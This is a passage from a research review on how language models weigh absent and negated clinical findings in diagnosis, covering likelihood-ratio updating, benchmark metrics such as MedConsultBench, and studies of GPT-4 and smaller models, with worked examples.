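On MEGA-CDP, this raised agreement with the reference conclusion from 83.2% to 96.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 74.3% to 92.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. More reasoning by the model did not have the same effect. MedAgents, a method in which several copies of the model discuss the case as specialists, scored 77.2% with Qwen3-8B, which is worse than asking the model once, and it needed about nine times as many model calls as MedDEx. (Agreement here is an average rating on a scale of 0 to 100, so these figures are not comparable with the accuracies that Chen and colleagues report.)

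Part of the gain comes from how the test was built. Lu and colleagues compiled their rules directly from the MEGA-CDP decision trees that Chen and colleagues had used to write the cases and reference answers. Once the model fills in the conditions correctly, the program should reach the reference conclusion almost automatically. The result does show that an 8-billion-parameter model can read these cases well enough, and that many of its errors came from applying the rules. In an ordinary hospital, someone would first have to turn the guideline into a correct tree.

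On MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice questions about cancer guidelines, the gain was small, with Qwen3-8B rising from 68.8% to 69.7%. Lu and colleagues explain that the program often leaves several answer options, and the model still has to choose among them.

A third comparison used 1,000 lung cancer cases and the treating doctors' written plans. A model and the program received the same patient data and had to choose one of nine treatment situations. The program agreed with the doctors' plans in 79.9% of cases. The model agreed in 38.3% when it saw only the list of situations and in 59.5% when it also saw the rules for choosing between them. Telling it to reason step by step did not increase agreement further, and adding nine worked examples reduced agreement to 35.4%.

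All the models in these experiments had 7 or 8 billion parameters. A leading model would probably make fewer mistakes applying the rules, as Opus 5.5 did with the calculators, and would gain less from the program.

A rule program can also treat an unstated finding as absent by itself. In the lung cancer rules, the program first checks whether a patient with metastatic disease has a driver mutation, a genetic change that some drugs target. Patients who meet none of the earlier conditions end up in a branch for tumors without such a mutation. As published, the rules would also send a patient there if nobody had tested the tumor. MedDEx can flag the mutation status as unknown to the model that writes the plan, but the program has already chosen the branch. Lu and colleagues did not test a version that checks for missing values more strictly or declines to decide. The code that Vera Zúñiga used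 for calculators would instead follow both branches, find that they lead to different treatments, and request the test result.

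## Whether absent findings move a model's diagnosis correctly

A model that reads "no nausea" correctly, and doesn't treat it as if nausea were never mentioned, still has to change its diagnosis by the right amount. Researchers can measure that change by giving the model the same case several times and altering only that finding.

### One headache in three versions

A 34-year-old woman has had a dozen moderate headaches in the past year, each lasting about six hours. The candidate diagnoses are migraine and tension-type headache. In one version of the case she has nausea during the headaches, in another she denies it, and a third doesn't mention it. The model gives a probability of migraine for each version.

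Suppose that 80% of patients with migraine have nausea, compared with 10% of patients with tension-type headache. The likelihood ratio for migraine is then 0.80/0.10, or 8, if she has nausea and 0.20/0.90, or 0.22, if she does not. A model that puts the probability at 50% when nausea is unstated should give these answers:

| Version | Probability of migraine | Log odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
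| Nausea unstated | 50% | 0 | – |
| Nausea present | 89% | 2.08 | +2.08 |
| Nausea denied | 18% | −1.50 | −1.50 |

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a finding adds or subtracts the same amount wherever the model starts:

log odds after = log odds before + log(likelihood ratio)

A model that starts at 70% should fall to 34% when the woman denies nausea. That is a drop of 36 percentage points instead of 32, but both are a drop of 1.50 in log odds. A researcher can therefore judge the change separately from the starting estimate, which may be wrong for other reasons. Dividing the observed change by the expected one gives the weight of the denial:

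weight = (log odds with nausea denied − log odds with nausea unstated) / log(LR−)

A weight of 1 is correct. At 0 the denial has no effect, above 1 it has too much, and below 0 it moves the diagnosis in the wrong direction.

Without the unstated version, a researcher can only reverse the denial, changing "no nausea" to "nausea". That should raise the log odds by 3.58, the sum of both steps. But a model might ignore every denial and still respond correctly when nausea is present. Reversing the denial would raise this model's log odds by 2.08, and the researcher might conclude that the model uses denials. Deleting the denial would reveal the fault, because the log odds would not change.

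Calculating the expected change correctly requires an accurate likelihood ratio. Headaches are a simple example but a poor real test, because the diagnostic criteria use nausea to separate migraine from tension-type headache. A study that applies those criteria will find hardly any nausea among patients with tension-type headache, which will make nausea look like stronger evidence than it is. Testing with a disease that can be diagnosed independently, such as streptococcal infection by throat culture, avoids this problem.

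Models also change their answers when nothing relevant has changed. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that, across 919 MedQA vignettes, swapping the patient's gender changed about one answer in seven, and so did rewording the case without changing its meaning. A researcher who tested only the gender swap could have attributed all of those changes to gender. For the headache case, a researcher would need several wordings of each version (such as "no nausea", "denies nausea" and "without nausea" for the absent finding) and would have to show that the model's answers differ more between versions than between wordings of the same version.

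The probability can come from the model's written answer or from the probability it assigns to the letter of each option. The second method gives finer measurements, but an option's position in the list can affect them. Testing the two headaches in both orders removes some of this effect. *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* warns that the probability of a model's next word is not a pretest probability.

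A researcher might save time by having a language model write the versions, but would need to check them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models to make a small, medically plausible change to a clinical case so that a specified different answer became correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded. In 57% of the failures, the change was plausible but did not move the answer far enough, and in 26% the model changed more than necessary. Many of these models evidently misjudged how far a finding moves a diagnosis, although the task also required them to rewrite the case.

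### The direction of the change

Liao and colleagues tested whether findings move a model's diagnosis in a sensible direction. They used five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, one general (Qwen2.5-7B) and four adapted for medicine. Most of the detailed results come from DDXPlus, a large collection of simulated patients, each with a structured list of symptoms and history and a set of candidate diagnoses.

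From each of 500 cases, the researchers chose eight findings, some present and some absent. They showed the model every combination of the eight, from none to all, and left the rest of the case unchanged. That makes 2⁸, or 256, prompts per case. For each set of visible findings T, they calculated the margin v(T), the log probability of a diagnosis minus that of its strongest rival. With only two candidates, the margin is the same as the log odds. They then looked for interactions, which are effects that findings have together beyond their separate effects. For a set of findings S,

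I(S) = sum over every subset T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where |S| is the number of findings in S. For two findings a and b, this becomes

I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

Suppose a model gives these margins for an asthma attack:

| Findings shown | Margin |
|---|---|
| Neither | −1.0 |
| Wheezing | 0.5 |
| No recent travel | −0.8 |
| Both | 1.7 |

With neither finding, the margin is −1.0. Wheezing alone raises it by 1.5, and the lack of travel alone raises it by 0.2. If the two effects added up, the margin with both would be 0.7. It is 1.7, so the interaction is 1.0, meaning that wheezing raises the margin more when combined with the lack of travel. Liao and colleagues classed interactions of at least 0.5 in either direction as strong.

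In this example, a researcher who tested findings one at a time would see only the 0.2. In the real data, testing single findings also missed all 11 errors that reviewers later confirmed, and testing pairs found four. Searching combinations of up to three findings found all 11, but only because the reviewers had drawn their cases from that search.

Most interactions are not errors. For example, two symptoms of the same infection may overlap, and evidence for pneumonia should lower the margin for asthma. The software therefore flagged an interaction as possible misuse of an absent finding only if it was positive and included a negated or excluding finding. Five medical reviewers judged 130 strong interactions of various kinds without knowing which model had produced them or how the software labeled them. They rated 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid.

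All 11 invalid interactions were among the 20 that the software had flagged for misuse of negated findings. In several, "no recent travel" counted as evidence for an asthma attack, allergic sinusitis or Guillain-Barré syndrome (in which the immune system attacks the nerves). Others involved the skin. For example, fields about a rash or whether it was peeling counted as evidence for an inguinal hernia (tissue bulging through the wall of the groin).

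The reviewers considered the other nine flagged interactions valid. For example, if the candidates include asthma and an infection people usually catch abroad, the lack of recent travel should favor asthma.

A positive interaction also doesn't prove that the denial raised the margin overall. Suppose the lack of travel had lowered the margin for asthma by 1.5 on its own, with the same interaction of 1.0. Adding it to wheezing would then lower the margin by 0.5, but the software would flag the pair anyway. The total effect of adding a finding is its own effect plus all its interactions with the findings already present, so one interaction isn't enough to tell which way the finding moved the diagnosis.

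The next table gives each model's accuracy on DDXPlus and the share of total interaction strength that the software attributed to misuse of negated findings. The last two columns come from a check on 200 cases and give the number of suspicious interactions of all kinds per case. The prompt omitted hidden findings in one version of the check and listed them as "not specified" in the other.

| Model | Accuracy | Negated misuse | Suspicious, findings deleted | Suspicious, "not specified" |
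|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 74.0% | 1.2% | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Med42-8B | 73.4% | 1.7% | 1.38 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8% | 2.7% | 2.38 | 2.17 |
| MedGemma-4B | 64.0% | 2.2% | 1.60 | 0.86 |
| BioMistral-7B | 54.6% | 3.0% | 1.38 | 0.15 |

The misuse share was small in every model. It was lower in the two most accurate models and highest in the least accurate one, which suggests that better models make this mistake less often, though five models are too few to establish a trend. When the prompt included "not specified", almost 90% of BioMistral's suspicious interactions disappeared, so most of them probably came from deleting text, but over 90% of Qwen's remained.

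The 11 errors among 20 flagged interactions are weak evidence of how often models misuse denials in general, because Liao and colleagues chose strong interactions for review and deliberately included many flagged ones. Flagged interactions made up 15% of the reviewed sample but only 2.5% of all strong interactions.

The misuse share also doesn't show whether a model ignores absent findings. The software flags a denial only when it helps to raise the margin for a diagnosis, so a model that ignored every denial would have a misuse share of zero.

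To test whether the odd interactions affected the final diagnosis, Liao and colleagues edited 86 cases and reran all five models. In the travel cases, they removed the statement that the patient had not traveled, marked travel as unspecified or changed it to recent travel. They counted a change as strong if the log probability of the correct diagnosis moved by at least 0.5, its margin moved by at least 1.0 or its rank changed. Among cases that the model had originally diagnosed correctly, strong changes occurred 11.6% of the time where the audit had found a large travel effect and 5.6% of the time where it had found a small one. The correct diagnosis changed rank only about 1% of the time in both groups.

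A present finding could have a far larger effect. When the researchers removed a family history of myasthenia gravis from one case, Qwen's margin for that disease fell by 9.5, so its odds relative to its strongest rival fell by a factor of more than 13,000. Qwen still ranked the disease first. A family history is evidence for myasthenia gravis, but hardly evidence that strong, and much of the effect probably comes from the disease's name appearing in the text.

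### GPT-4 after a negative test

The audit can't show whether a change was the right size, because it has no published likelihood ratios to compare the change with. The survey by Morgan and colleagues allows this comparison. It has estimates before a test, after a positive result and after a negative result, which correspond to the versions of the headache case where the finding is unstated, present and denied.

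In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the survey's five cases, 100 times each. After a negative result, GPT-4's estimates had a smaller average error than those of the 553 practitioners in all five cases. For pneumonia, its estimates were off by an average of 10.7 percentage points, compared with 39.5 for the practitioners.

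The table shows the medians for the four realistic cases. GPT-4's implied likelihood ratio is its median odds after the negative result divided by its median odds before it. The last column shows the published ratio.

| Disease | Correct after negative | Practitioners after negative | GPT-4, before → after | GPT-4's implied ratio | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 10–19% | 50% | 72% → 25% | 0.13 | 0.3 |
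| Breast cancer | below 0.05% | 5% | 1% → 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.05–0.24 |
| Poor blood supply to the heart | 0.4–3% | 5% | 3% → 5% | 1.7 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Urinary infection | 0–0.1% | 5% | 26% → 5% | 0.15 | 0.1 |

After a negative X-ray, GPT-4's estimate of the chance of pneumonia was closer to the correct value than the practitioners' was, partly because two of its errors offset each other. It started at 72%, far above the correct range of 25–42%. Using the published likelihood ratio, a negative X-ray should have lowered 72% only to about 44%. GPT-4 gave the X-ray too much weight and lowered its estimate to 25%, which was closer to the correct value than 44%.

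In the heart case, GPT-4's median estimate rose from 3% to 5% after a normal exercise test and to 69% after an abnormal one. A normal and an abnormal result can't both make a disease more likely, so at least some runs must have moved in the wrong direction after the normal test for the median to rise. Even so, GPT-4's average error after the normal test was less than half that of the practitioners (4.0 points against 8.6), because the practitioners had started with a higher estimate and their answers varied more.

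For breast cancer, the update was about the right size. The published table contains an error, since it gives a median of 1% before the mammogram but puts the middle half of the answers at 2%. Starting from 2% would give a ratio of 0.1, which is also within the published range.

GPT-4 correctly put the chance of disease at 0% after a negative result on an imaginary test that never misses the disease. Rodman and colleagues note that it solved this case formally as a statistics problem, which it did not do for the realistic cases.

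The comparison of average errors also favors GPT-4 because its 100 answers come from one model, while the practitioners' 553 come from different people. For urinary infection, both medians were 5% after a negative culture, but the average error was 7.3 points for GPT-4 and 11.8 for the practitioners, because some practitioners gave much higher estimates. Consistency is an advantage, since a patient who sees a single doctor is exposed to that variation, but a consistent estimate can still give a negative result the wrong weight.

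GPT-4 did less well after positive results. It was more accurate than the practitioners in two cases, about the same in two and worse in one. In the urinary case, the patient had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms of an infection. GPT-4 apparently followed the question's wording and treated this as an infection, while some practitioners recognized that it was not.

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave the same five cases to OpenAI's o1-preview, a later model that reasons at length before answering. Its estimates were similar to GPT-4's and only modestly better overall. The clearest improvement was in the heart case, where its estimates after the test were much more accurate than those of GPT-4 or the practitioners.

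All five cases concern test results. A model is unlikely to overlook a negative X-ray, because it comes right after the question it answers. A patient's denial of a symptom in the middle of a long history is easier to miss, and these five cases don't show how much weight GPT-4 would give it.

### Script concordance tests

Medical educators use script concordance questions to examine updates without asking for probabilities. Each question gives a short case and a hypothesis, adds new information, and asks how it changes the likelihood of the hypothesis. The answers usually run from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change.

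The score depends on what a panel of experts answered. Under the usual scoring rule,

credit = number of experts who chose the answer / number who chose the most popular answer

Suppose the hypothesis is migraine and the new information is that the patient has no nausea. Of 15 experts, nine choose −1, four choose −2 and two choose 0. A model that answers −1 then earns 1 point. An answer of −2, which moves too far, earns 0.44, and 0 earns 0.22. An answer of +1 or +2 moves in the wrong direction and earns nothing. The experts themselves would average 0.75, so 100% is not a realistic target.

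Liam McCoy and colleagues collected 750 such questions from ten sets in several countries. The preprint of their study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compares four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 resident physicians (who are still in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (who have completed it). For the journal version of 2025, the team tested ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists five of the scores:

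| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but scored below senior residents and attending physicians. They often chose the extreme answers, and the models trained for reasoning rarely chose 0.

About 30% of the questions added information that should not have changed the hypothesis. The Gateway, which interviewed McCoy for *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, reports that the models treated this information as significant about 90% of the time, while human clinicians recognized that it was irrelevant and ignored it.

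Small errors in weighing absent findings can compound, because patients deny many symptoms that have no bearing on the diagnosis. Suppose a patient denies ten irrelevant symptoms, and a model wrongly gives each denial a likelihood ratio of 0.8. The combined ratio is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 10%. The errors would partly cancel out if some denials raised the probability and others lowered it, but that isn't guaranteed.

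The models' errors may partly come from how they interpret the question. Ordinary exam questions seldom add information that has no effect, so a model trained on many of them could learn to expect that any new information matters. Doctors' notes routinely list symptoms the patient denies, and a model might handle those better than a single fact that the question singles out. The experts' 0 is also approximate, since a finding with a likelihood ratio of 0.95 lowers the probability slightly.

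The overall scores combine results for information that should make a diagnosis more likely, less likely or neither, so they don't show whether models are worse at using evidence against a diagnosis than evidence for it.

University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) attributes some of the overconfidence to recent attempts to improve models' reasoning. That explanation fits o1-preview, which reasons at greater length than GPT-4o but scored lower. But o3, also a reasoning model, had the highest score, so training a model to reason doesn't always make it worse at this task.

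*Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a seemingly opposite result from a simulated oral exam in which models requested information about a patient step by step. Models whose confidence shifted more as the information arrived, in either direction, tended to improve more in diagnostic accuracy. Large shifts help when the evidence is strong and do harm when it is irrelevant, so the two results are compatible if most of the information in the oral exam was relevant because the models had asked for it.

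### Consistency with Bayes' rule

GPT-4's estimates in the heart case contradicted each other, and a researcher can find such contradictions without knowing the correct likelihood ratio. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared models' updates with likelihood ratios that they took from the same models. In one of their examples, a speaker remarks on preferring novelists who observe society, and the model has to complete a sentence about the speaker's favorite author. For a pair of authors, c₁ and c₂, and a remark x,

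expected change = log [P(x given c₁) / P(x given c₂)]

observed change = log [P(c₁ given x) / P(c₂ given x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

All of these probabilities come from the model. The researchers got P(x given c₁) by putting the author first and measuring the probability the model assigned to the remark. If the model followed Bayes' rule exactly, the two changes would always be equal.

They made 6,460 such comparisons for each model, across ten subjects. For each model family, the table shows the larger of the two models they report in detail. The slope is the observed change per unit of expected change.

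| Model | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Slope | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Pythia | 12.0 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 10.3 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8.0 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.8 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

Larger models were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.91 between consistency and the logarithm of parameter count across all the models. But even the best model moved in the wrong direction, by its own standard, about a quarter of the time, and its changes averaged less than half the size they should have been. If a model with a slope of 0.48 treated nausea the same way, the denial of nausea in the headache case would lower the probability of migraine from 50% to 33% instead of 18%.

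The low slopes may exaggerate the problem. Imran and colleagues suspect that the slopes are low partly because the remarks were much less probable than the names. Random error in the expected changes would flatten the slopes too. The models were also small by current standards and trained only to predict text, without the further training that prepares a chatbot to answer questions.

These models changed their estimates too little, whereas those in the script concordance study often changed theirs too much. Both results could occur if models change their estimates by roughly the same amount for every finding, which would make them overreact to irrelevant findings and underreact to decisive ones. These two studies don't show whether any one model does this, because they tested different models on different tasks. Running the three-version test on absent findings with likelihood ratios ranging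 from near 1 to below 0.1 could show whether one does.

Such a test would still depend on whether the probability a model states is related to what it recommends. A patient's denial of a symptom could change the recommended treatment without changing the stated probability, or the reverse. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision about the same patient in another. If the stated probability captures all the information about the diagnosis that is reflected in the model's decision, the decision should not help predict who has the disease among patients with the same stated probability.

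Suppose a model states a 30% chance of migraine for each of 100 patients and recommends migraine treatment for 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 turn out to have migraine but only 10 of the others do, the model's recommendations reflect information that its stated probability left out. For example, a patient's denial of nausea might have changed the recommendation but not the probability.

Across diagnostic tasks in four medical settings, Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions contained information that their stated probabilities did not. The amount was small for the strongest models, so their stated probabilities are a reasonable guide to how they will act. Those probabilities may still be inaccurate, because a model can act consistently on a wrong estimate.

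## Asking rule-out questions and excluding diagnoses

Unless asked, patients seldom mention symptoms they do not have, so a model that talks to them has to choose which symptoms to ask about and then use the answers to exclude diagnoses.

### Choosing a question whose likeliest answer is "no"

One way to compare questions is by how much uncertainty each is likely to remove. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a differential diagnosis. If p is the probability of a diagnosis, then

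entropy = −[sum over the diagnoses of p × log₂(p)]

Entropy is 0 when one diagnosis is certain and 1 bit when two are equally likely. A question's expected entropy, calculated before it is asked, is the average of the entropy after each possible answer, weighted by the chance of that answer. The best question by this standard has the lowest expected entropy.

Suppose a woman has burning urination, and her doctor puts the chance of a urinary infection at 70% and of vaginitis at 30%. The entropy is 0.881 bits. Suppose also that discharge occurs in 10% of urinary infections and 80% of cases of vaginitis, and frequent urination in 90% and 60%. The doctor has time for one question:

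| | "Any discharge?" | "Do you urinate often?" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of "no" | 69% | 19% |
| Urinary infection after "no" | 91% | 37% |
| Urinary infection after "yes" | 23% | 78% |
| Entropy after "no" | 0.426 | 0.949 |
| Entropy after "yes" | 0.771 | 0.764 |
| Expected entropy | 0.533 | 0.799 |
| Expected reduction | 0.348 | 0.082 |

Asking about discharge is four times as useful as asking about frequent urination, even though the doctor expects a "no". Frequent urination is typical of the leading diagnosis, but a "yes" would raise the chance of infection only from 70% to 78%. A model that asked mainly about symptoms that were likely to be present would ask about frequent urination instead.

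Entropy does not measure how dangerous a disease is. Suppose a patient with a headache has a 2% chance of bleeding around the brain. A question that bears only on the bleeding can remove at most 0.14 bits, even if the answer settles whether the patient has it. The question about discharge would be more valuable by entropy alone. A model that chooses questions for real patients therefore also has to weigh the harm of missing each disease.

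### MedConsultBench: consultations with simulated patients

*MedConsultBench* (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 19 models ask the right questions. The team, at the Chinese company Meituan, drew on 35,792 anonymized online consultations from 17 medical departments. They broke each case into small statements, such as "fever for 3 days" or "no chest pain", which the simulated patient reveals only when asked a suitable question. The software matches each question to the nearest of 100 types that real doctors ask and deflects questions that fit none of them. A model can ask up to 20 questions before it must give a diagnosis and a treatment plan, and it then answers the patient's follow-up questions.

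One of the 22 metrics is the average reduction in entropy per question, calculated from probabilities that a small language model estimates. Among the models, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 0.038, and Llama 3.1 8B lowest, at 0.015. A reference set of real consultations scored 0.2825.

However, the metric undervalues some denials because it counts any increase in entropy as zero. If the woman with burning urination says she does not urinate often, the entropy rises from 0.881 to 0.949. Her answer is evidence against the leading diagnosis, but the question scores zero, the same as a pointless one.

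Another metric penalizes unnecessary questions. For each diagnosis, the benchmark has a list of up to 12 findings that a doctor needs, including some important absences. The penalty is

redundancy = total weight of findings revealed outside the list / total weight of the list

A minor symptom has a weight of 1, and a red flag such as chest pain has a weight of 3. The list covers only the patient's actual diagnoses, so if chest pain is not on it, asking about it to rule out a heart attack counts as redundant, with three times the weight of a question about a minor symptom. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest redundancy of any model, at 0.83, compared with 0.033 for the real consultations. Some of that gap may come from wasted questions, but some probably comes from the lists, which Qiao and colleagues built partly from real consultations.

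### A metric for negative evidence, without scores

MedConsultBench also defines a metric for using absent findings, called Negative Evidence Utilization (NEU). Physicians list the absent findings in a case and the diagnoses that each should influence. A language model acting as judge then checks whether the tested model's written explanation cites each finding and uses it correctly:

NEU = pairs cited and used correctly / all relevant pairs

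(The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.)

For example, a patient who has had a cough for three weeks might have four relevant pairs of absent finding and diagnosis: no fever with pneumonia, no fever with influenza, no weight loss with tuberculosis, and no heartburn with reflux. The model writes that pneumonia is unlikely without a fever and tuberculosis is unlikely without weight loss, but it doesn't mention influenza or reflux. This covers two of the four pairs, so its NEU is 0.5.

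NEU directly measures what most benchmarks leave out, but Qiao and colleagues publish no NEU scores for any of the 19 models. They also exclude it from their comparison of the judge's ratings with physicians' ratings.

Under this definition, a model loses the same credit whether it never asked about heartburn or asked and ignored the answer. It can also gain credit for mentioning a symptom the patient denied, even if the denial had no effect on its diagnosis. The judge's instructions also give "using negative evidence to support a diagnosis" as an example of incorrect use. A judge that followed this literally would mark a model wrong for correctly reasoning that the absence of discharge supports a urinary infection.

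The closest published figure is a composite score for explanation quality, available for three models. It is the average of four ratings: use of positive findings, use of negative findings, medical plausibility and expression of uncertainty. Qwen3-32B scored 0.65, GPT-5.1 scored 0.75 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.79. A model with perfect ratings on the other three parts would score 0.75 without using any negative finding. Gemini's average rating for negative findings could therefore be anywhere from 0.16 (4 × 0.79 − 3) to 1, and the other two models' ratings could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

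### The 80% failure rate on differential diagnosis

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models draw up a differential diagnosis, using 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in steps, with questions on the differential, tests, final diagnosis and treatment. Many questions have several correct options, and the model must select all of them. The team ran 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, three times on each case.

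Every model failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) gives the same figure and also reports that the models' failure rates on the final diagnosis were below 40%.

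That wording may make the lists sound worse than they were. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. With partial credit, accuracy on the differential was around 75%, according to Peter Attia MD's commentary *Clinical performance of AI models*. The two figures are compatible. If a question lists six diseases and a model judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right in 0.75⁶, or 18%, of cases and fails the other 82%.

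The failure rate also doesn't distinguish between two opposite errors, keeping a disease that the patient's denials have made very unlikely and dropping one that is still possible. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single answer, which is the second error. That may be right, but a model that listed too many diseases could have the same failure rate.

The gap between the differential and the final diagnosis also has several possible causes. By the time of the final diagnosis, the model has test results it lacked earlier, and a question with fewer correct options is easier to answer perfectly. No physicians took the test, so it is unclear how often a doctor's list would match the answer key exactly. The researchers also switched off optional reasoning modes. Models designed for reasoning did better overall than the others, so the results probably understate what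 the same models could do with those modes on.

### "None of the other answers"

In an ordinary multiple-choice question, a model can find the right answer without excluding the wrong ones. It only has to prefer one option to the rest. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed this shortcut. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of those 68 questions, reasoning step by step:

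| Model | Original | Correct answer replaced | Drop in points (questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 (6) |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 (11) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 (18) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 (23) |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 (25) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 (26) |

(The paper's text gives three of the drops to different models, but the counts in its table add up.)

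Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the questions would do equally well on both versions, so the drops point to pattern matching. A model may have learned that certain symptoms go with a certain answer, or may have seen the question in training. When the familiar answer is missing, it picks the next most familiar one.

But the new version is also harder for a model that does reason, because to choose "none" it must reject every other option outright instead of just ranking them. If a question has four wrong options and a model rejects each one 90% of the time, independently, it rejects all four only 66% of the time. In that case the drop would show a weakness in excluding diagnoses, but not a reliance on memorized patterns.

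The way models have learned to answer exam questions could also explain part of the drop. A question that asks for the "most likely" diagnosis encourages a model to pick the least bad option, and the model may have learned that "none" is rarely correct. Researchers could test for this with questions whose other options are all absurd, such as a list of heart diseases for a patient with a broken wrist. If a model still avoided "none", the reason would not be a lack of medical knowledge.

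Some of the 68 questions may also have a second defensible answer. In 32 of the original 100, the clinician did not accept "none" as correct because removing the best option left another reasonable one. The questions are also not all about diagnosis. In the paper's example, the original correct answer is "Reassurance", a way of managing the patient.

The two models trained for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest drops. All six models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current models.

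### Negating findings to test the leading diagnosis

Medical teachers ask students how a diagnosis would change if a key symptom were absent. You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, built this exercise into a diagnostic system. Several copies of a language model play the parts of medical specialists:

1. One copy reads the case and chooses the specialists, and another proposes three possible diagnoses.
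2. For each diagnosis, a specialist picks out the findings that support it and edits them. The edit may negate a finding ("fever" becomes "no fever"), remove it, replace it, or make it weaker or stronger. The specialist can also insert a new finding.
3. The system measures how far each edit changes the model's confidence.
4. The specialists discuss the results until at least 75% agree. If they never do, another copy of the model acts as judge and chooses.

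The measure in step 3 is the counterfactual probability gap. If d is the diagnosis for the original case and d′ is the diagnosis for the edited one,

gap = |P(d given the original case) − P(d′ given the edited case)|

Suppose the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.80. After the edit to "no fever", it still diagnoses pneumonia, but the probability falls 0.45, to 0.35, so the diagnosis depends heavily on the fever.

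The formula works less well when the diagnosis changes. If "no fever" makes the model switch from pneumonia at 0.80 to bronchitis at 0.80, the gap is zero even though the fever determined the diagnosis. The system partly corrects for this by also comparing the names of the two diagnoses when it selects which edits to discuss. But the specialists can still misread a small gap. In the paper's worked example, a man has fluid in his lungs after a brain hemorrhage. Removing a group of findings that included the absence of other causes changed the diagnosis to fluid caused by heart trouble. The gap was small, and the specialists dismissed the group as unhelpful for distinguishing the diagnoses.

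You et al. tested seven models on two sets of emergency cases and one set of published case reports. Their system had the highest average accuracy with every model. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, averaging 39.0%, 13.2 points more than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The medical model m1 gained only 2.2 points. DeepSeek-R1 reached 55.2%, 4.1 points above the next best method, and GPT-5 mini reached 62.1%.

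To find out how much the edits contributed, the researchers removed them and kept the rest of the system. Accuracy with Llama fell from 43.3% to 23.3%, more than when they removed any other part. But that test had only 30 cases, so correct diagnoses fell from 13 to 7. The main test sets were also small, with 80 to 100 cases each.

Of the edits made to the published case reports, negation changed the probability most, by a median of 0.41. Llama's probability therefore changes when a supporting finding becomes absent, but neither this study nor the audit by Liao and colleagues can show whether the change is the right size.

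Two physicians also compared 12 pairs of explanations. They trusted the new system's explanation more in 66.7% of their judgments and the ordinary one more in 16.7%. They noted that the new system's explanations gave more detail on why other diagnoses had been ruled out, but they also reported factual errors in those explanations in 37.5% of their ratings.

The system works only with the findings it receives and cannot question the patient. Inserting findings into a case could help identify which questions to ask. If adding "jaw pain when chewing" to a headache case would change the diagnosis, and the record does not mention jaw pain, the model should ask about it. You et al. use inserted findings to test a diagnosis, not to choose questions.

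### Denials that the patient never made

Even a well-chosen question is of little use if the note records the answer wrongly. Many clinics now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. A scribe could write "denies chest pain" when nobody mentioned chest pain, and a person or program reading the note later would take this as evidence against a heart attack.

There is good evidence that ambient scribes invent information. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes an outpatient trial in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen invented content, including drug allergies and smoking status that had not come up in the consultation. An invented "no known allergies" or "never smoked" would be an absent finding with no basis, but the survey results don't show how many of the invented entries were negative.

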